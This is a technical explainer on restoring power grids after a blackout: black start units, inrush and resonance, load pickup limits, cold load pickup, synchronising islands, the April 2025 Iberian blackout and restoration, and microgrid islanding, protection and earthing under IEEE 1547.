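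Leftover magnetism in a transformer's core also reduces the benefit of a battery's soft start. *Accelerated Transformer Energization Sequence for Inverter Based Resources in Black-Start Procedures* (2025) reports experiments in which abruptly energising a magnetised transformer drew more than twice the rated current. A soft-start method designed to prevent inrush still drew about the full rated current, leaving an inverter little spare capacity. Demagnetising the core first remedies this, and a black start plan for a battery should include that step.

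### Resonance

The capacitance of a line and the inductance of the generator feeding it form a circuit with a natural frequency, much like a weight on a spring. That frequency is roughly

f₀ × √(short-circuit power / line charging)

where f₀ is the grid's normal frequency. With 300 MVA of short-circuit power, the 400 kV line in the example resonates at 50 × √(300 / 64), or about 108 Hz. This is awkward, because transformer inrush contains a strong component at twice the grid frequency, which is 100 Hz here. The inrush can keep pushing the circuit near its natural frequency, and the voltage builds up instead of settling. On a healthy grid with 10,000 MVA behind the same line, the resonance would be at 625 Hz, where inrush has little effect. The 220 kV line resonates at about 235 Hz even with the weak source.

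Customers' load normally damps such oscillations. In *On the damping of power systems during inverter-based blackstart*, Anta and Cifelli (2024) calculated that on a line with no load they decay at a rate of ½ × (R/L + G/C), where R is the line's resistance, L its inductance, G its leakage conductance and C its capacitance. For ordinary lines this rate is small compared with the oscillation's frequency, so the voltage swings many times before it settles.

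Anta and Cifelli also show that a stronger voltage controller follows the target voltage more closely but raises the frequency of the oscillation without making it fade any faster. A control loop that imitates a resistor is more promising. Raising the voltage slowly also reduces the risk, and some operators take several minutes to do it, but protective relays may trip during a slow rise, and nobody knows in general how slow the rise must be. Anta and Cifelli analysed a simplified single-phase line with an ideal source, so their results are more useful for choosing a control method than for setting limits on a particular line.

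Hu and Bisewski saw no danger of resonance in their plan, which had shorter, lower-voltage lines and no large capacitors. The two papers don't really conflict, because with little line charging the natural frequency is too high for inrush current to excite strongly.

Resonance produces a high, distorted voltage that persists after a transformer is switched on, when an ordinary inrush dip would already be recovering. A basic voltmeter shows the high voltage but not the distortion, so planners need to identify risky combinations of line and transformer beforehand. The simplest precautions are to connect some load first and to avoid energising a large transformer at the end of a long, empty line.

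### Starting the next station's motors

The next station's pumps and fans have some of the largest motors on the grid. A motor starting from rest draws several times its running current, again mostly reactive, until it picks up speed. Suppose a 5 MW pump motor draws six times its normal current, or about 33 MVA. On a source with 300 MVA of short-circuit power, the voltage drops by roughly 33 / (300 + 33), or 10%. The drop is larger at the end of a long path.

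A motor's torque varies with the square of the voltage, so at 80% voltage a motor produces only 64% of its normal torque. It may then stall and keep drawing its starting current until it overheats or trips. Low voltage can also release the magnetic switches that keep other motors running. In a successful start, the voltage dips and then recovers as the current falls. If the voltage stays low and the current stays high, the motor is stalling and the operator has to disconnect it.

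Staff start the motors one at a time, with valves or dampers set to keep the mechanical load light. They may also raise the voltage a little beforehand, whereas the empty line required lowering it. Together the motors are a large load for a single unit. A 500 MW coal station needs 35 to 40 MW, which is more than a third of a 100 MVA hydro unit's capacity. PJM therefore has its members pick up a station's essential equipment in steps where they can.

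### How large a block of load can be

Connecting customers slows the generators just as losing a power station does, so the same formula, f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S), gives the initial fall in frequency, with ΔP now the size of the new load. For one 100 MVA unit with H at 3 seconds on a 50 Hz grid, a 5 MW block gives

50 × 5 / (2 × 3 × 100) ≈ 0.42 Hz per second

and a 20 MW block gives 1.7 Hz per second. With no response from the governor, the larger block would take the frequency from 50 to 47.5 Hz in 1.5 seconds. The smaller one would take six. A hydro governor, held back by the slow response of the water, has time to catch the smaller fall but probably not the larger.

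NESO requires its black start providers to keep frequency between 47.5 and 52 Hz while they pick up load in blocks of at least 10 MW, about the smallest blocks into which local networks can divide their customers. It also requires at least 400 MVA-seconds of inertia, the product of H and S. At that minimum, connecting a 10 MW block would initially make the frequency fall at about 0.6 Hz per second. It would fall faster with the hydro unit in the example, which has only 300 MVA-seconds.

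PJM gives its operators limits by type of plant, as a share of the generator's rating:

| Type of plant | Largest sudden load | For a 100 MW unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuelled steam | 5% | 5 MW |
| Hydro | 15% | 15 MW |
| Gas turbine | 25% | 25 MW |

These are rules of thumb for what a unit can survive. They apply to the manual effective from 15 June 2026. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) lists changes to only two attachments in that revision, and neither contains these limits. In routine work, PJM wants smaller load steps. Operators raise the frequency slightly above 60 Hz before each step and keep it between 59.75 and 61 Hz. If it falls to 59.5 Hz, they bring in reserves or disconnect customers, using the rule that shedding 6% of the load on a small island raises the frequency by about 1 Hz.

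Hu and Bisewski recommend limiting each normal load pickup to about 5% of running capacity. In their simulation, each 5% block lowered the frequency by 0.3 Hz, and the generator's controls corrected it in about a second. Their limit is stricter than PJM's for hydro and gas because they wanted to give customers acceptable power quality as well as keep the system running.

As more stations start, the operator can connect larger blocks of load. In an example from PJM's manual, an island has 300 MW of steam plant, 400 MW of gas turbines and 100 MW of hydro. Taking 5% of the steam capacity, 25% of the gas turbine capacity and 15% of the hydro capacity gives a maximum block of 15 + 100 + 15, or 130 MW. The same calculation limits how heavily the operator can load any one generator, because losing it affects the others in the same way as adding a load of equal size. A generator already at full output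 adds nothing to the total because it cannot produce more power.

The choice of customers matters as well as the number. If an operator reconnects feeders with low-frequency relays too early, the frequency dip from the next block of load may switch them off again, and losing too much load at once can push the frequency dangerously high. PJM waits to reconnect these feeders until ordinary blocks no longer cause dips deep enough to trip the relays.

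### Cold load pickup and minimum output

When power returns, the load is often larger than it was before the outage. Normally, only some refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners run at any moment, but after an outage most of them start together, which is called cold load pickup. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) divides the effect into a surge of a few seconds, as motors and transformers come on, and a longer phase of minutes to hours, as appliances return to their normal cycles.

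Hachmann, Becker and Braun (2022), in *Cold Load Pickup Model Adequacy for Power System Restoration Studies*, fitted a curve to measurements from 31 outages in Austria and Germany:

P(t) = P₀ × (1 + a × e^(−t/τ))

Here P₀ is the settled load, a is the initial excess as a fraction of P₀, and τ is the time the excess takes to shrink to 37% of its starting value. The mean a was 0.63, and the median τ was 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes. A feeder that settles at 5 MW would therefore start at 8.2 MW, fall to 6.1 MW after ten minutes and be close to normal after half an hour. With the 100 MVA unit, frequency would initially fall at 0.68 Hz per second instead of 0.42. To keep the first jump to 5 MW, the operator would need a feeder with a normal load of about 3 MW.

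Values vary widely around the average. At one standard deviation above it, the same feeder would start at about 10 MW. The mean τ is also unreliable. In the table it is 776 hours, evidently because a few extreme fits distort it, while Timmermann and colleagues enter the same number as seconds.

Hachmann and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an outage and the size of the excess. By contrast, *A Novel Feeder-level Microgrid Unit Commitment Algorithm Considering Cold-load Pickup* (2023) uses a model, based on household data for heating and air conditioning, in which a longer outage makes the peak last longer, up to a cap. The results probably differ because customers own different appliances. A region with electric heating or heavy air conditioning use should plan for the longer peak, especially in extreme weather, and shouldn't use the Austrian and German figures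 without checking them.

The generator also needs enough load. Below a certain output, a boiler's flame becomes unsteady or a hydro turbine vibrates, and the unit may trip. Hu and Bisewski put the typical minimum at 30 to 60% of full output, so a 100 MW unit would need 30 to 60 MW of load, or six to twelve blocks of 5 MW. As cold load pickup fades, the output can fall back below the minimum, and rooftop solar panels reconnecting in the restored area reduce it further. Hachmann and colleagues therefore advise running the black start unit with a larger margin above its minimum than one based on the settled load alone.

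Generator loading also has an upper limit, because the next transformer will need reactive power. When Hu and Bisewski loaded the generators to 70% of capacity, one of their two simulated islands ran out of reactive power and collapsed. At 60%, all 57 switching operations succeeded. On these figures, a unit with a minimum output of 60% has almost no usable operating range until a second generator joins it.

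### What can go on paper and what needs measuring

Most of these calculations depend on equipment that changes slowly, so engineers can work out line charging, reactor settings, transformer taps, motor dips and block limits years in advance, without AI, and print the results. The *System Restoration Manual* (2019) from NYISO, New York's grid operator, describes a list of line charging for the lines at 230 kV and above on its restoration diagram, and a procedure with the switching steps, the voltages to hold, and where and how much load to restore. NYISO checks the procedure at least every five years by simulation, testing or analysis of real events. In Britain, NESO's *EU NCER* (2025) assigns the starting instructions for each black start plant to a local plan that the companies agree beforehand.

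The same sheets can list cold load pickup as a range. *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids* (2025) represents it with one multiplier for each of the first three time steps after reconnection. Planners could print three such multipliers beside each feeder.

Detailed study beforehand can let operators energise a line much earlier. Without it, PJM's rule of 20 MW per mile means a 50-mile line at 500 kV needs 1,000 MW of load. With detailed information about the system, PJM accepts 3 MW per mile if nearby equipment can absorb 3 Mvar per mile. The same line then needs only 150 MW of load and 150 Mvar of absorption.

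A study done beforehand cannot establish which lines a storm has brought down, which breakers opened or how much power a station can produce that day. NESO's *Secondary Generator Restoration Guidance* asks generating companies to declare in advance how large a load step each unit can take and how long it must wait between steps. During a restoration, the control room asks for these figures again, along with the unit's minimum and maximum output and its reactive range, and a wind farm's answers depend on the wind at the time.

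Before closing each breaker, the operator needs up-to-date readings of voltage, frequency, and the generators' real and reactive output. Station staff can read these from the meters and telephone them in. The operator compares the reactive margin with the printed figure for the next line or transformer, and the remaining real power with the expected cold load. If the last block of load lowered the frequency more than the printed estimate, the next block should be smaller.

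## Joining islands into one grid

Once a black start unit has restarted a second station and picked up enough load to run steadily, the operator has a working island. Crews elsewhere may have built others, and a neighboring grid may never have failed. The operators still have to connect these energized sections, and a bad connection can black out both sides.

### Building up and energising down

Operators can restore a dead grid from the bottom up, using several black start units to build separate islands and joining the islands as they grow. They can also work from the top down, taking voltage from a live neighbouring grid over a tie-line (a line between two grids) and extending it into the dead grid one section at a time.

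A live neighbouring grid helps mainly because of its size. A 100 MW block of load, which the 100 MVA hydro unit in the earlier examples could not carry, barely changes the frequency of a grid with 50,000 MVA of machines running. Frequency therefore hardly limits load pickup. The limits are instead the tie-line's capacity, the neighbouring grid's spare reserves, and voltage, which rises because each extra section of lightly loaded line adds reactive power.

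The top-down method needs an undamaged tie-line, a neighbouring grid with power to spare and an agreement on how to use it. It is slow to reach places far from the border. If the tie-line trips, everything beyond it loses power again, and the method doesn't work if the neighbouring grid has collapsed too.

The bottom-up method needs working black start units, suitable load nearby and staff who can keep a small island steady for hours. One island can fail without affecting the rest, but a small island has little capacity to absorb a mistake, and joining n islands takes at least n − 1 successful breaker closures.

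### Synchronising step by step

Two separate islands never run at exactly the same frequency, so the phase angle between their voltage waves keeps changing. If the frequencies differ by Δf hertz, the angle changes by 360 × Δf degrees per second. At a difference of 0.1 Hz, it changes by 36 degrees per second, and the waves line up once every ten seconds.

1. The operators choose a substation where both islands are live on either side of one open breaker, with instruments to compare them. They check that both islands are stable and have spare capacity.
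2. They match the voltages, usually by adjusting the generators or transformer taps in the smaller island.
3. They bring the frequencies close together, again by adjusting the smaller island. They often leave it running slightly fast, so that it delivers a little power when the breaker closes instead of suddenly having to absorb some.
4. Someone watches a synchroscope, a dial whose pointer shows the phase angle, and gives the command just before the pointer reaches zero. A breaker that takes 0.1 seconds to close needs a lead of 3.6 degrees when the frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz. A sync-check relay blocks the command if any difference is too large.
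5. After closing, the operators check that the power flow across the breaker settles, and then close a second line if they can, so that one trip won't separate the islands again.

Typical limits for connecting a large generator to a grid are differences of 10 degrees in phase, 5% in voltage and about 0.07 Hz in frequency. When joining two parts of a transmission grid, companies often accept a phase difference of 20 or 30 degrees, because the lines and transformers on either side reduce the shock.

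The voltage across the open breaker is 2 × V × sin(δ/2), where V is the voltage on each side and δ is the phase angle between them. Suppose the hydro unit, with 300 MVA of short-circuit power, joins an island with 3,000 MVA. Closing the breaker at 10 degrees causes a surge of about 48 MVA, half the unit's rating. At 60 degrees the surge is 273 MVA. At 180 degrees, with the waves opposed, it reaches 545 MVA, nearly twice what the unit would feed into a short circuit at its own terminals. Such a surge can twist a shaft or loosen the windings, and relays will probably trip the generator before anyone can react. If the phase is right but the frequencies are too far apart, the rotors may fail to pull into step, and power swings back and forth until a relay separates the islands.

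Before closing a breaker between two areas that are already connected elsewhere, operators have to change the power flows until the phase angle across it is small enough. The areas run at the same frequency, so the synchroscope pointer stands still, and waiting won't bring it to zero.

### Who leads on frequency

The first unit in an island runs with zero droop, but two such units in the same island would work against each other. If one speed sensor reads a hundredth of a hertz higher than the other, one unit keeps closing its gates while the other keeps opening them, until one is at full output and the other at zero. So when two islands merge, one plant or area continues to set the frequency and the others switch to droop.

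Operators normally choose the side with more running capacity and reserve. Immediately after the breaker closes, the common frequency is roughly the average of the two, weighted by inertia. If the hydro unit has 300 MVA-seconds of inertia and runs at 50.1 Hz, and the larger island has 6,000 MVA-seconds and runs at 50 Hz, the common frequency is about 50.005 Hz. An island that joins a live continental grid adopts that grid's frequency. Where several grid operators share a newly joined region, European rules require them to name one as frequency leader, by default the one whose area responds most strongly to a frequency error.

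### The collapse of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal started with excessive voltage. During the half hour before it, power on the European grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which left Spain's lines lightly loaded and producing more reactive power. Spanish rules also required wind and solar farms to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW from 12:32, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further. This explanation comes from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report of ENTSO-E's expert panel.

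At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW followed at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW went within two seconds. Each loss removed more reactive power absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The rest was available, but staff had to connect it by hand, and the system had collapsed by 12:33:24, before they could do so.

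Relays disconnected customers in response to low frequency, as designed, but the danger was high voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that this load shedding raised the voltage further, though blocking it would not have saved the grid. Within weeks of the blackout, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) stressed Spain's low inertia in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*. In the panel's later simulations, Spain fell out of step with France even with more inertia, which is evidence against that explanation.

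### How Spain joined its islands

Spain began restoring power with electricity from France and Morocco and added black starts, while Portugal began with black starts and later got help from Spain, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). All times below are in Spanish time and come from ENTSO-E and the government inquiry published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office.

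| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France live, in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco live |
| 13:07 | First Spanish customers supplied, 31 MW at Irún |
| 13:35 | Line from France to Catalonia live |
| 15:14 | First thermal unit connected |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black start stations running |
| 17:49 | Duero and Basque islands joined |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal live |
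| 18:43 | Asturias-Cantabria island joined to the Basque island |
| 19:32 | Southern and Duero islands joined |
| 19:40 | Central and southern islands joined |
| 19:53 | Catalan and Basque islands joined |
| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid complete |
| About 04:00 | Spanish transmission grid complete |

The Basque, Catalan and southern islands were each connected to a live neighbouring grid. Hydro stations started other islands on the Duero, in Galicia, and in Asturias and Cantabria. According to Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, eight black start islands were operating by 15:30.

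Many of these bottom-up efforts didn't last. Power Magazine lists failures in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, where neighbouring areas had to supply the voltage. La Moncloa found that several stations required to provide black start could not run stably and connected only after receiving voltage from another island, usually one tied to a neighbouring country. An island called Asturias-Cantabria still appears in the log at 18:43, so either part of it survived or staff had rebuilt it.

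An island connected to a live neighbouring grid could also fail. The link with Morocco disconnected unexpectedly in the early afternoon, and operators had to restart the southern island at about 14:34.

The log contains five joins among six islands, the minimum possible. Morocco supplied the south over an AC line, so the southern island ran at Morocco's frequency until 19:32. Operators then joined it to the Duero island, which also resynchronized Morocco with Europe. The frequencies were easier to match at 19:53, because Catalonia and the Basque Country were both already running at the French frequency. Spain's automatic generation control restarted only at 00:06, with a single participant at first. During the four hours in between, the rest of the continental grid could hold Spain's frequency.

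By 22:00, Red Eléctrica had energised 62% of its substations but restored only 43% of demand, because customers had to wait for enough generation, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. France sent up to 2 GW and Morocco 900 MW, according to Linnert and colleagues, and gas plants raised their output from about 5 GW before the blackout to 12 GW. Thirty-one thermal units were connected by 03:09. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

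### Outside power for nuclear plants

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, and emergency diesel generators ran the pumps that remove this heat at all five Spanish nuclear sites. One diesel at Trillo failed to start, and a reserve generator replaced it. Operators give high priority to restoring outside power to nuclear sites because the sites then no longer depend on the diesels and their fuel. None of Spain's reactors contributed to the restoration.

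At 13:31 Red Eléctrica confirmed a small island around the Ribarroja hydro station on the Ebro to supply auxiliary equipment at a power plant, probably nearby Ascó. According to the government's log, every nuclear plant had confirmed a secure outside supply by 14:46. The *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), from the Spanish nuclear regulator CSN, gives a less clear-cut account.

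| Site | Trouble with outside supply | Length of alert |
|---|---|---|
| Vandellós | None listed | 4.8 hours |
| Ascó | None listed | 5.2 hours |
| Almaraz | Supply from one hydro station failed at 13:55; another restored it between 14:35 and 17:20 | 11.7 hours |
| Trillo | A 220 kV supply that came back at 14:03 failed four times before it held at 20:28 | 13.8 hours |
| Cofrentes | One of two hydro supplies failed at 15:28 and returned at 18:05 | 14.8 hours |

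Vandellós and Ascó are both in Catalonia, where voltage from France arrived an hour after the collapse. This more reliable source may explain why their alerts were shorter, although five sites are too few to be sure. CSN found that staff had to repeat many of the switching operations because the procedures were written for a local outage, with the surrounding grid still working.

### Portugal's two stations

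REN, the Portuguese grid operator, had two black start stations under contract, the 159 MW hydro plant at Castelo de Bode and the 990 MW gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro. It called on them at 12:35 and 12:43, according to PAC World, a trade magazine. Both failed at first. They started successfully at 16:11 and 17:26, so Portugal had no island for more than three and a half hours.

Staff then reconnected customers in steps of about 5 MW, and later 10 and 30 MW. Portugal had been using about 5,800 MW before the blackout, so restoring all of it would have taken nearly 200 steps even at 30 MW each. Luís Seca of INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, says further collapses occurred during the recovery, and the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) also mentions that operators had to rebuild some islands. REN restored the areas around the two stations first and worked outwards. REN's *Power outage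 across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) lists hospitals, security forces, airports, and rail and road transport as its priorities.

At 18:36, voltage from France crossed into Portugal through the Spanish substation at Aldeadávila, on the Duero. This was presumably possible only because operators had joined the Duero and Basque islands 47 minutes earlier, so a delay at the breaker joining them would have delayed Portugal's restoration as well. Seven tie-lines between Spain and Portugal were live by 22:33, but a faulty breaker at Cartelle delayed an eighth until 02:37. By 22:00 Portuguese time, REN had power at 85 of its 89 substations and switching stations (REN, *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m*, 2025).

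Portugal's energy regulator has since told REN to contract two more black start stations. Pedro Amaral Jorge argues that more stations complicate restoration, because each has to synchronise with the rest, and that a poorly coordinated recovery can fail (Lusa, 2026). He is right about the extra work if every station builds its own island. But an operator can keep the additional stations in reserve, and on 28 April a third station that started promptly could have given Portugal an island hours sooner.

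### Solar power on a weak island

The blackout began at midday, with hours of sunshine left. One problem the panel identified was that operators could not keep some islands stable because of renewable generation outside their control.

Rooftop solar causes trouble because it reconnects minutes after the load does. After a trip, many inverters wait until the voltage has been steady, typically for three to five minutes according to La Moncloa. Suppose a feeder has a settled load of 5 MW and 4 MW of rooftop solar. With the average cold load pickup measured in Austria and Germany, it draws 8.2 MW when the operator reconnects it and 6.9 MW after five minutes. When the panels then return, the generator supplies only 2.9 MW. If the hydro unit is carrying ten such feeders, its load drops from 69 to 29 MW, perhaps below its minimum output. If all the panels returned at once, frequency would initially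 rise by more than 3 Hz per second.

Red Eléctrica cannot directly observe many installations below 1 MW or signal them to stay off. Operators can energise feeders with little solar first, or leave those with the most until evening. The panel wants clear rules for this, because energising lines with a lot of solar too early can make a fragile island collapse. Large plants are easier to hold back. Red Eléctrica kept a limit on renewable, cogeneration and waste plants until 07:03 the next morning, and at noon that day solar farms were still delivering only about half their forecast output.

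Fixed-logic automation can help correct a surplus of power. ENTSO-E recommended in 2018 that generators reduce their output once frequency passes 50.2 Hz, and inverters that follow this rule start to correct the surplus without an outside signal. Older inverters may instead trip, wait and reconnect, which repeats the problem.

### Where the telephones failed

The person watching the synchroscope may be a hundred kilometres from the generator whose speed has to change, so people at the two sites need to be able to talk to each other. On 28 April the grid operators' voice systems kept working, and Red Eléctrica and REN stayed in constant contact. But voice systems failed at distribution companies and generators, so the control room could not reach some of the people it needed.

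All five nuclear sites also had communication trouble, though each kept up the contact its emergency plan required. The regulator's inspectors at Almaraz could not reach its emergency room by telephone until 21:35.

Several distribution companies also could not operate substations remotely, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to connect load. They had to send crews by road, which lengthened the outage for the customers those substations served. The panel has recommended 24 hours of voice communication independent of the public networks.

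### Central decisions and local work

Much of the restoration was local. Station staff started the turbines, and governors and voltage regulators kept them steady. Emergency diesel generators started automatically when voltage was low. A sync-check relay compares the two sides of its own breaker and needs no outside information.

Other decisions required a view beyond one island. Someone had to divide the dead grid into areas, decide which station got the first cranking power, and share the available megawatts among competing distribution companies. Someone also had to choose where islands would meet and who would set the frequency afterwards. A crew on the Duero could not have known that its connection to the Basque Country would open a route to Portugal. Endesa's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* describes how the Spanish utility combined local and central coordination, with a team in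 each of its three affected regions and another in Madrid, while Red Eléctrica divided the transmission grid into islands.

To join six islands, operators need only a few dozen figures, such as frequency, spare capacity, the largest safe block of load and the voltage at each possible meeting point. They can collect these by telephone if the telephones work. Ricardo Bessa of INESC TEC doubts that AI alone could manage such blackouts, because they are too rare to provide enough training data and unfold too fast. He favours combining AI with the physical equations of the grid. Speed is more of a problem in the collapse, which took seconds, than in a restoration lasting most of a day, but the shortage of data affects both.

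Power from neighbouring grids that were still running shortened this outage. Voltage from France returned across the border 11 minutes after the collapse, and the first Spanish customers had power 23 minutes later. Portugal, whose only neighbour had also lost power, had no island running until 16:11. If France and Morocco had collapsed too, nobody could have sent that help. Galicia, Andalusia and the other regions where black starts failed would have had to wait for power from whichever Spanish islands stayed running, and Portugal would have depended on two stations that had both failed at the first attempt.

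## Separating a microgrid from the grid and reconnecting it

In the blackout of 28 April 2025, most Portuguese customers had to wait for a distant power station to start and then for their turn to be reconnected. Customers in a microgrid can avoid much of that wait if the microgrid can disconnect from the failed grid, supply its own loads and later reconnect without damaging anything.

### The procedure

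1. **Detect the loss of the grid.** A relay at the boundary measures voltage and frequency. It has to ignore a passing dip but act before the microgrid's own sources trip.
2. **Open the boundary switch.** Until it opens, the microgrid's sources are trying to feed the dead network outside as well.
3. **Shed excess load.** Suppose a microgrid uses 1,000 kW and is importing 400 kW when the switch opens. If its battery has only 250 kW to spare, relays have to disconnect at least 150 kW almost immediately.
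4. **Establish voltage.** A grid-forming inverter or a generator takes over voltage and frequency. If the microgrid has gone dark, this source has to build up the voltage from zero.
5. **Run.** Operators or a controller match load to the available power and save enough stored energy for the night.
6. **Synchronise.** Once the grid's voltage and frequency are back within their normal ranges, the microgrid adjusts its own to match.
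7. **Reconnect.** The boundary switch closes, the inverters return to their grid-connected settings, and operators restore the loads they shed.

A planned separation, before a storm or line maintenance, is much easier than an unplanned one. Operators can first adjust the local sources until almost no power crosses the boundary, so opening the switch hardly disturbs either side.

### Seamless transition or local black start

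In a seamless transition, customers never lose power. The alternative is to let the microgrid go dark, open the boundary switch and carry out a small black start. Some utility microgrids run this sequence automatically.

| | Seamless transition | Blackout and local black start |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | None, or a dip lasting a few cycles | Seconds to minutes, or longer if staff have to travel |
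| Local source beforehand | Running, with enough spare power to replace the import | Can be off |
| Boundary switch | Fast, often electronic | Ordinary breaker |
| Load | Relays shed the excess at once | All disconnected, then reconnected in blocks |
| Typical failure | Too large an imbalance at separation | Flat control battery, transformer inrush or cold load pickup |

An electronic switch can open in less than one cycle, while a mechanical breaker usually takes several. The difference matters when a nearby short circuit causes the outage, because the voltage inside the microgrid also collapses until the switch opens. A microgrid that separates smoothly in a planned test may therefore still lose power in a real fault, so it also needs a black start procedure.

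A clinic can tolerate a short blackout if its critical equipment has its own small batteries. For many sites, using these batteries is simpler than keeping a large battery or generator ready at all times.

### Why rooftop solar switches off

Most rooftop solar has to switch off in an outage because of the anti-islanding rule. IEEE 1547-2018, the American standard for connecting local sources to distribution networks, requires a source feeding an accidental island to stop supplying power and disconnect within two seconds. The utility and the owner can agree to extend this limit to as much as five seconds. Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram (2022) explain in *A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* that after tripping, the source stays off for five minutes by default.

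The rule protects line workers, who might touch a live wire they believe is dead. It also protects equipment from reclosers, which are switches that open on a fault, wait briefly for it to clear, and close again. If solar panels keep the line beyond the recloser live at 60.5 Hz while the grid runs at 60 Hz, the line's voltage moves 180 degrees ahead of the grid's in one second, and a recloser closing at that moment connects two opposite voltages.

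Some reclosers close in under two seconds, so the time limit can't prevent harmful reclosing on its own. The standard therefore requires other measures against it. One option is a signal from the utility that trips the solar plant directly.

An accidental island can last only if local output almost exactly matches the load in both real and reactive power, and the circuit naturally resonates near the grid's frequency. Voltage and frequency then barely change when the grid connection is lost, so an inverter that only checks for abnormal values may not detect the loss. Modern inverters also create small disturbances, for example by pushing the frequency slightly up or down. These barely affect a large grid but disturb a small island enough that the inverter shuts down. Laboratories certify inverters by testing them in the worst case, with a load tuned to match the inverter's output and resonate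 at about 60 Hz.

Engineers have long disagreed about how serious the danger is. A 2002 study for the International Energy Agency put the risk of electric shock from an islanded solar system at about one in a billion per person per year, compared with an existing risk of about one in a million. It still recommended keeping the protection, which many inverters already had. Narang and colleagues note that this evidence is two decades old and say they found no newer formal study. Solar is now far more common, so a close match between output and load is probably more common too.

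### What IEEE 1547 requires of a planned island

The same standard lets a source form an intentional island instead of shutting down, as long as the island disconnects from the utility's network. A house with a battery and an isolating switch can therefore keep its power on during an outage, while a neighbor's ordinary solar panels shut down.

Narang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of Functional Technical Requirements for Intentional Islands*, distinguish islands confined to a customer's own wiring from those that include utility lines. A hospital campus is usually the first kind, and a town the second. In both cases the owner and the utility have to agree in advance how the site will respond to abnormal conditions. The main requirements are these:

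- During a scheduled separation, the sources have to keep sudden voltage changes within set limits.
- Special island settings for voltage trips, frequency trips and droop can take effect only after separation.
- Sources not designed for islands can take part only with the island operator's permission. Otherwise they have to switch off.
- Before reconnection, grid conditions have to be acceptable and the two sides have to match.
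- Returning sources have to raise their output gradually. At sites below 500 kVA, units can instead return at full power after randomised delays.

Narang and colleagues think the standard should still guide how equipment behaves after a customer's site has separated from the grid, although it was written for sources running in parallel with the grid and arguably stops applying at that point. They also note that none of the standards they reviewed covers black start in detail, so a microgrid's designers have to work out that procedure themselves.

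Ordinary rooftop inverters keep their anti-islanding protection active inside a planned island, where they try to shift the frequency slightly to check for a grid connection. If a strong grid-forming source holds the frequency steady, they keep running as they would on the main grid. On a weak island they may trip, and the microgrid loses their output when it can't draw replacement power from the main grid.

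### Faults that relays can't see

Most fuses and simple relays on distribution lines detect a short circuit by its high current. This works on a large grid, whose generators can deliver many times the normal current into a fault. Inverters limit their output current, usually to less than twice the rated value, to protect their own switches.

Take a 1 MVA battery inverter on a 12 kV line. Its rated current is

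1,000,000 / (√3 × 12,000) ≈ 48 amperes

so it supplies less than 96 amperes even into a solid short circuit. The grid might supply 4,000 amperes at the same point. A relay set to trip at 400 amperes would clear the fault in the second case and do nothing in the first. The fallen wire could stay live until the inverter's own low-voltage protection shut down the whole island.

Engineers can lower the relay's current setting when the island forms, but if they set it too low, a starting motor or transformer inrush will trip the relay. They can instead use relays that respond to low voltage, but a fault makes the voltage sag all over a small island, so it is hard to tell which branch has the fault. Differential relays compare the current entering a section with the current leaving it. They work with far less fault current but need a communication link between the two ends.

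At the Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid, the Californian utility PG&E uses protection settings that depend on the microgrid's operating state, according to its *EPIC Final Report*. A switch position can select the settings, so changing them needs only fixed-logic automation.

A bigger inverter also helps by supplying more fault current. According to Energy-Storage.news' *California utility PG&E launches microgrid scheme for vulnerable communities and critical facilities*, PG&E recommends a grid-forming battery inverter rated at least three times as high as the distribution transformer inside the boundary. For a 300 kVA transformer, that means at least 900 kVA. If a 900 kVA inverter can carry 1.2 times its rating, it can supply 3.6 times the transformer's rated current to a fault.

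### How earthing changes

Earthing, or grounding, connects a network's neutral point to the earth. According to the manufacturer Eaton, the utility's supply normally determines the type of earthing for equipment it serves directly. When the boundary switch opens, the microgrid may lose its neutral's connection to earth.

Without a grounding source, a single wire that falls to the ground draws very little current, so an overcurrent relay has almost nothing to detect. The voltage between each of the other two wires and earth also rises to √3 (1.73) times normal. On a 12 kV line it goes from 6.9 to 12 kV, which can damage surge arresters and customers' equipment connected between one wire and earth.

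The usual remedy is an earthing transformer, which gives the island its own neutral connection. Some microgrids connect it only while islanded, because a second path to earth during normal operation would divert fault current away from the utility's relays. Connecting the transformer is then part of the separation sequence, and the island should not start if the earthing switch fails.

### An energy budget for essential services

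Suppose a small town's clinic, water pumps and telephone exchange together use 200 kW on average. For the table, we assume that solar panels average 15% of their rated output over the whole day and that a diesel generator burns 0.27 litres per kWh.

| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for one day | 200 kW × 24 hours | 4.8 MWh |
| Solar to supply an average day | 4,800 kWh / (24 × 0.15) | About 1.3 MW |
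| Battery for one dark day | 200 kW × 24 hours | 4.8 MWh usable |
| Diesel for one day | 4,800 kWh × 0.27 | About 1,300 litres |

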